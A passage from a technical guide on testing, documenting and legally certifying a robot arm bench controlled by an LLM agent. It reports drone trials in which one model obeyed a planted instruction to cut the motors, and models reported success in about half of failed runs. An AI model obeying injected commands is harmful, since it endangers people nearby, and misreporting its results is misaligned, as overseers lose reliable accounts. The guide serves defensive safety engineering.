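Tests that exercise only the planner miss errors in the connections below it. A test that sends a goal and checks that the planned path avoids the holder passes even when the robot controller reads the path in the wrong units. Ramos Silva and Burke found such an error in their battery check. The drone interface's documentation described the charge as a fraction between 0 and 1, but the autopilot software returned 77 for 77%. The low-battery action was set to start at 0.25, so it would never have started. They also found five cases in their code where confusion between altitude references turned "20 m above home" into a command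 to fly underground.

An agent can respond differently each time to the same request. On four real flights, Ramos Silva and Burke told Claude Haiku 4.5 to hover for about five seconds. The aircraft hovered for 8.0, 10.0, 19.5 and 41.3 seconds. The model had no clock or waiting function, so it waited by requesting status reports. The 8-second flight alone would have given a tester no reason to expect the 41-second one. Testers can fix this by giving the model a tool that waits for a set time, because ordinary software can keep time accurately.

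A short series of tests without a failure does not prove that failures are rare. Twenty successes in 20 runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%, by the same calculation as for the humanoid's 12 trials. In the drone trials, no aircraft crossed the virtual boundary in 110 attempts to send it 50 km away. But the model refused to send the command in 48 of those trials, so only 62 tested the boundary check. If the check's failures were random, 62 clean results would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%. For a fixed rule like this one, reviewing the code and testing values just inside and outside the boundary provide better evidence than more repetitions. Bench tests cannot realistically provide the 3 million failure-free hours needed to demonstrate the PL d limit.

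Pass criteria can also change during testing. Ramos Silva and Burke disclose that they changed four test or scoring settings after flights had begun, and all four changes made passing easier. The effect was small; for example, increasing the permitted landing distance turned three failures into passes. An integrator can avoid this problem by writing down each criterion before the first run and keeping the original score if the criterion later changes.

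### Which tests to repeat after a change

A regression test set is a fixed collection of tests that engineers repeat after every relevant change to check that what worked before still works. At the bench, the set contains ordinary requests, hazardous requests, misleading labels and the fault list. Whenever the agent causes trouble in daily use, the integrator adds a recording of the incident.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
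|---|---|
| New model or model setting | All agent tests, several times each; silent or late agent |
| New prompt | All agent tests, several times each |
| New tool or skill | All agent tests; checker rules and wrong units; the new tool in simulation and on the real arm at reduced speed |
| New version of the checker, ROS 2 or DDS | Replay of all recordings; flood, wrong units, stale image, lost network and expired certificate; a laptop without keys |
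| New gripper, heavier part, higher speed or new brakes | Stopping time and distance |
| New safety program or parameters | Stuck channel, emergency stop, power loss and reset; stopping time and distance |

Changing a model's settings can matter as much as changing the model. In the drone trials, Grok 4.20 obeyed a planted instruction to cut the motors in all ten attempts with reasoning switched off, but refused every time with reasoning switched on. The form of the tools matters too. When Hübel and colleagues replaced structured tool calls with typed text commands, one model's success rate fell from 58.0% to 44.3%, although the robot's skills stayed the same.

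Small differences may be due to chance. The same agent design scored 54.7% in Hübel and colleagues' main comparison and 58.0% when they reran it as a reference. An integrator therefore can't conclude much from a change of three percentage points after editing a prompt. The number of hazardous commands deserves more attention than the success rate, because the two can rise together.

The integrator doesn't need to repeat the stop tests, which are the slowest, after changing the model or prompt, as long as the safety route and the arm's permitted speed, load and reach stay the same. If a new tool lets the arm lift a heavier part or pick up a new object, the integrator has to go back to the risk assessment, whether or not the law treats the tool as a change to the machine. Counting protective stops during the first weeks with a new model is also useful, because they wear out the contactors.

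Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The integrator should request a fixed version where the provider offers one. If none is available, running a short set of test requests each morning with the arm's power off may reveal a change before the shift begins, though it could miss a subtle one.

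## Documenting conformity and keeping it valid after changes

The tests gave the integrator stopping times and fault records, and showed that a light curtain had to move 59 mm. These records don't identify which risk each result addresses or which risks have no result. A safety case makes those links in a structured argument, with evidence, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place.

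The argument starts from one top claim, which the integrator divides into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The sketch below is for the bench with the loading slide, where people reach into the arm's space only to clear a jam and the stop function needs PL d. Its top claim is that, within its stated limits, the bench is acceptably safe for everyone near it, whatever the agent commands.

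| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The risk assessment covers every movement the arm can make and every object it can hold | Hazard list by task, tool and phase of life; names of the reviewers | An object or a use that nobody thought of |
| The stop function reaches PL d and stops the arm in time | PFH of 1.65 × 10⁻⁷; longest measured stop of 398 ms; curtain at 765 mm plus a tolerance | Worn brakes or a longer gripper |
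| Nothing the agent sends can weaken the stop | Wiring diagrams, key switch, parameter checksum; stop tests during agent and network faults | A forgotten cable between the networks |
| Hazards that a stop can't handle have their own protection | Temperature sensor and gate, shape of the jaws, screen, blade storage | A colleague who carries a hot part past the gate |
| The other claims stay true while the bench is in use | Change records, periodic tests, logs | A change that nobody reported |

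The claim about the risk assessment is the weakest because nobody can measure how many hazards a review missed, whereas the integrator can measure a stopping time. An agent that accepts any sentence also gives the review more possible hazards to consider. Good evidence for the stop function doesn't compensate, because a stop protects only against movement. Narrowing the claim does help. For example, jaws that can hold fewer kinds of object leave fewer hazards to overlook.

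A safety case can also make people wrongly confident that a system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. Writing down what would prove each claim wrong makes that mistake harder to make.

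The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires technical documentation but doesn't require a safety case by name. The manufacturer must keep this documentation for at least ten years, and authorities may request the source code or programming logic in it if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as human-readable software, so a language model's weights don't qualify. If the agent is outside the safety functions, an authority can check the safety controller's program without the weights.

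### Who answers for what

The robot maker's documentation for the arm doesn't cover the bench. An arm without a gripper can't perform a specific application, so the law treats it as partly completed machinery, and Hartmann and colleagues note that ISO 10218-1:2025 does the same. The maker issues a declaration of incorporation, which covers only the requirements relevant to the arm. The declaration can't cover the position of the curtain or the objects in the gripper, because the maker didn't choose them. A PL d certificate for the arm's stop circuit shows how reliably the circuit responds to a signal, but not whether the signal will arrive in time.

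| Party | Answers for | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The arm, its safety functions and its stopping data | Declaration of incorporation |
| Makers of the curtain and safety controller | Those devices, as safety components | EU declaration of conformity |
| Integrator | The complete bench, including the risks the agent adds | EU declaration of conformity |
| User | Use within the limits, training, periodic tests and its own changes | Workplace risk assessment and test records |
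| Model supplier | What its contract and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models require | Model documentation |

An integrator who delivers the bench without the agent is still responsible for it, because the legal definition of machinery includes an assembly that lacks only the software for the application its manufacturer foresaw. A workshop that builds a bench for its own use also counts as the manufacturer. The Regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. This exemption may cover an experimental rig, but it is unlikely to cover a robot that a laboratory runs for years.

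The model supplier has the fewest duties relating to the bench. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires suppliers of models for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. This requirement doesn't apply to high-risk AI in machinery or to agents outside the high-risk class, so the integrator has to negotiate these points in the contract, above all a fixed model version and notice before the supplier withdraws it.

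### When a notified body must take part

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves. For the categories in Part A of Annex I, they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

Part A covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving". It also covers machinery with such a system built in, though the notified body then assesses only that system. The bench is outside Annex I because its stop function uses a light curtain and a conventional safety controller. If the integrator removed the curtain and relied on the agent to keep the arm away from people, Part A could apply.

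The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, points out that it is unclear whether the term covers only systems that keep learning in use, or also those that stopped learning before delivery. The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning better, but the broad one better serves the purpose of outside assessment, since a trained network can miss a crouching person whether or not it is still learning.

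The answer may matter less than it seems for a camera that detects people, because Part B of Annex I lists devices that detect the presence of persons, as well as logic units for safety functions. The European Commission's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that makers of Part B products may declare conformity themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements. Otherwise they too need a notified body, so a maker of a trained detector without such a standard needs one on either reading.

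The same rule affects ordinary light curtains and safety controllers if the standards for them are late. Existing type-examination certificates under the Directive remain valid until they expire, so a buyer should ask for the certificate and its expiry date.

TNW suggested that a Model Hardware Standard file might be a regulated safety component. Part A wouldn't cover the file, because it contains fixed limits and doesn't learn. Part B would cover the driver that enforces those limits if a manufacturer sold the driver as a logic unit for safety functions.

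The Regulation also has requirements for control systems whose behaviour or logic evolves and that work with varying autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. It is again unclear whether the requirements apply to a fixed model, but an agent creates new logic whenever it writes a program, so a careful integrator will meet them anyway. The safety controller can enforce the movement space. The task is harder to define when a person sets it in a sentence, and the checker's list of typed actions is the most practical definition.

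### Whether ISO 10218:2025 is harmonised in the EU

A harmonised standard gives manufacturers a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal. ISO 10218:2025 has this status, but only under the old Directive. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts on 7 September 2026 and repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, so the presumption lasts about four and a half months. Hartmann and colleagues describe the 2025 edition as lacking mandatory regional endorsement, which is out of date since the September listing.

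In January 2025 the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set out the standards needed for the new Regulation. According to the minutes from April 2026, the first list of these standards is a priority, but the September decision covers only the Directive. In CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the annex that links the standard to the law also refers to the Directive. The Regulation adds requirements, such as protecting software against corruption, so listing the standard under it may take more than changing the reference.

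If an integrator sells a bench in December 2026, following ISO 10218:2025 creates a presumption of conformity. If it sells an identical bench in February 2027 and no new list has appeared, it has to explain in the documentation how the bench meets each requirement. The standard is still the obvious starting point. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to use current technical standards during this gap and to consider the state of science and technology.

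The documentation should also justify the Performance Level. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO 10218-2:2025 suggests PL d for a protective stop and PL c for an emergency stop. A designer may accept these defaults or do a more extensive risk assessment to choose another level. The bench with the slide matches the PL d default for a protective stop. Without the slide, the risk graph gave PL e, so an integrator who knows that result shouldn't use the PL d default.

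### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act would have placed a second set of requirements on high-risk AI in machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed this by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They will include rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes* concludes that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

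Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the move concerning because AI increasingly performs functions that mechanical safeguards once did. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in other regulated products to the same date, so it doesn't create a gap in time. Workers could still lose protection if the Commission's text is late or weaker than the Act. The Omnibus requires a consistent level of protection, but nobody can check whether the Commission's text provides it until that text exists.

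The agent at the bench should remain outside the high-risk class. An AI system is high-risk under these product rules only if it is a product or a product's safety component, and that product needs third-party assessment. The Omnibus excludes AI that only automates work or makes it more convenient, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The integrator can rely on this exclusion only with the curtain in place, by arguing that the person stays protected when the agent fails.

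### The Cyber Resilience Act

Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products with digital elements supplied in the EU, including the arm, the safety controller and a finished bench that an integrator sells. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally of at least five years. An arm may stay in service for fifteen years, so a buyer should negotiate a longer support period.

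The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and extend to products already on the market. The Omnibus on AI did not change these dates. A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the product's security. Developers who give away open-source software outside a commercial activity are not manufacturers under the Act. An integrator who sells a bench with ROS 2 therefore has to watch for flaws in Fast DDS and can't assume its developers will send a warning.

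### The United States and China

The United States has no counterpart to the EU declaration for machinery. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, so it applies its general rules on machine guarding and on isolating energy during maintenance. The general duty clause also requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards.

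ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the American adoption of ISO 10218:2025. It is voluntary, but OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. OSHA's rules bind the employer, so a buyer should make R15.06 part of the purchase contract and ask the integrator for the full risk assessment.

China has presented a national framework of standards for humanoids and other AI-controlled machines. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, it has six parts, including one on safety and ethics, and more than 120 institutions contributed. The six individual standards that take effect in April 2027 mostly cover performance. Neither the framework nor these standards replace the Machinery Regulation for Chinese humanoids sold in the EU.

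### Four changes at the bench

A user who changes the bench may legally become its manufacturer. This happens if the change is a "substantial modification", which is a physical or digital change that meets two conditions. First, the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Second, it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a change must repeat the conformity assessment for the affected machine.

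The definition doesn't cover every change that adds a hazard. If a change brings hot parts to the bench and a fixed screen is enough protection, the safety control system stays the same and the change isn't substantial. The parts can still burn someone, so the user should update the risk assessment after any change that adds a hazard.

**The supplier updates the model.** The stop function doesn't depend on the model, so its PFH, the stopping times and the curtain's position remain valid. The integrator reruns the agent's regression tests and reviews every hazard that a stop can't handle. If the old model had been the only thing keeping hot parts out of the tray, the integrator would have to prove that protection again. A robot maker's PFH also usually holds only up to a stated number of stops a year. If the new model triggers 60 speed-limit stops an hour, two shifts a day produce 230,400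 a year.

**The agent writes a new program.** This may happen several times an hour, too often for an integrator to reassess the bench each time. Reassessment isn't necessary as long as the risk assessment covers every movement the arm can make. The checker simulates the program, a person approves its first run, and the log stores its checksum. If a program handles an unlisted part or uses a new location, it is outside the limits, and the integrator has to revisit the risk assessment before running it.

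**Someone fits a new gripper.** Keeping the agent outside the safety functions saves almost no work here, because the change affects the distances and forces on which they depend. Suppose the gripper is 80 mm longer and its weight raises the longest stopping time from 398 to 420 ms. The separation distance becomes

S = 1,600 × 0.420 + 128 = 800 mm

This is 35 mm more than before, and the distance is now measured from a point 80 mm closer to the person, so the curtain has to move out by 115 mm. The integrator also has to reassess the gripping force, the workspace limits, what the jaws can hold and what happens when power fails. If the new jaws can hold a knife and the bench therefore needs an extra sensor connected to the safety controller, the change is probably substantial. An integrator can avoid this by specifying from the start which grippers can be used on the bench, including their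 maximum length and mass, and assessing the worst combination.

A ROS 2 security patch can't wait weeks for a new assessment while attackers exploit the flaw. At the bench, the patch doesn't have to wait because the stop signal uses no ROS 2 messages. The integrator replays the recordings, checks that a laptop without keys still can't join the network, and updates the list of installed software. On the Siemens humanoid, whose stop command passes through an ordinary Linux computer, a patch could delay or disable the stop, so the tester would have to repeat the stop tests as well.

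Separation also fails to limit the work if a change connects the two routes. For example, a technician might leave a cable connected between the agent's network and the safety controller after an update. Every change record should therefore include a check of the cables and the parameter checksum, even if the change seems to affect only the agent.

### Logs that allow reconstruction

The Machinery Regulation requires a tracing log of interventions and safety software versions, kept available for five years after each upload. For evolving machines with varying autonomy, it also requires data on the decisions of software-based safety systems to remain available for one year. These records don't cover the agent's images or tool calls, so an integrator who kept only what the law requires could show that the arm stopped but not why it was moving towards the holder.

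The log should therefore record the same data as the tests, from the prompt to the state of the stop wires, with timestamps from one clock. Storage is not an obstacle. Saving six joint positions (48 bytes) 250 times a second over two shifts on 240 days produces about 166 GB a year, and a 200 kB image for each of 60 commands an hour adds 46 GB. The images may show identifiable workers, so the user also has to follow data protection law.

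The agent must not be able to edit the log. Its own account cannot replace the log, because models in the drone trials reported success in about half of the failed runs.

Suppose a person clearing a jam reports that the gripper came towards their hand. The log shows that the arm stopped 380 ms after the beam broke, so the stop function worked. It also shows that the checker accepted a command based on an image 2.1 seconds old. The integrator can tighten the checker's rule and leave the safety function unchanged. If the arm had taken 480 ms to stop, it would have to stay out of use until someone found the cause.

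### Periodic tests of the stops

The Regulation requires machinery to let users test its safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer must describe any special test procedures. The intervals below are examples. The last limit assumes that the integrator allowed a 10% tolerance on the longest stopping time when positioning the curtain.

| When | Test | Take the arm out of use if |
|---|---|---|
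| Start of each shift | Break the light curtain with a test rod while the arm moves slowly | The arm keeps moving, or restarts without a reset and a start command |
| Every month | Press each emergency stop and compare the parameter checksum | A stop fails or the checksum differs from the record |
| Every year and after work on the brakes | Measure the worst-case stop ten times | The longest stop exceeds 438 ms |

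A person has to carry out these tests and sign off on them, because an agent that could mark a test as passed would have a part in the safety function.

### Reporting incidents

A manufacturer who has reason to believe that a machine doesn't conform must correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine also presents a risk, the manufacturer must inform the authorities. The integrator of the bench can do this only if the user reports what happened, so the contract should require the user to do so.

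| Event | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Non-conforming machine that presents a risk (EU) | Manufacturer | Immediately |
| Actively exploited vulnerability (EU) | Manufacturer | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix |
| Severe security incident (EU) | Manufacturer | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, final report one month later |
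| Death at work (US) | Employer | 8 hours |
| Hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye at work (US) | Employer | 24 hours |

EU employers also have to report serious accidents under national law. Near misses usually fall outside these duties, but they are the best evidence on the weakest claim in the safety case, which is that the reviewers found every hazard. For example, a person jumping back from a hot part can reveal a hazard that the reviewers missed.

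### Withdrawing the agent's access

The user should decide before the first shift what will disconnect the agent, because a supervisor with late orders has reasons to let it continue. At the bench, any of these events would be enough:

- Someone is hurt, or escapes injury only by luck.
- The agent reaches or tries to reach the safety controller, the reset or another program's keys.
- The model, prompt or tool list differs from the tested version.
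- The log has a gap that nobody can explain.
- Protective stops become much more frequent.

The last condition needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the agent normally causes three protective stops per shift, independently of one another. Nine or more would then occur by chance in about 0.4% of shifts, or roughly twice in a year of 480 shifts. Disconnecting the agent at the ninth stop therefore loses little production and catches a sudden deterioration within one shift. A failed stop test is more serious because the whole arm must then stay out of use, whoever commands it.

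A switch that disconnects the agent's computer from the checker works immediately, whereas revoking the agent's SROS2 identity would be too slow. The arm may finish a movement that the checker has already approved, and the bench can then continue with an ordinary program that calls the same tested skills. A named person reconnects the agent only after finding the cause and repeating the tests it affects. If nobody finds the cause, the bench keeps using the ordinary program.
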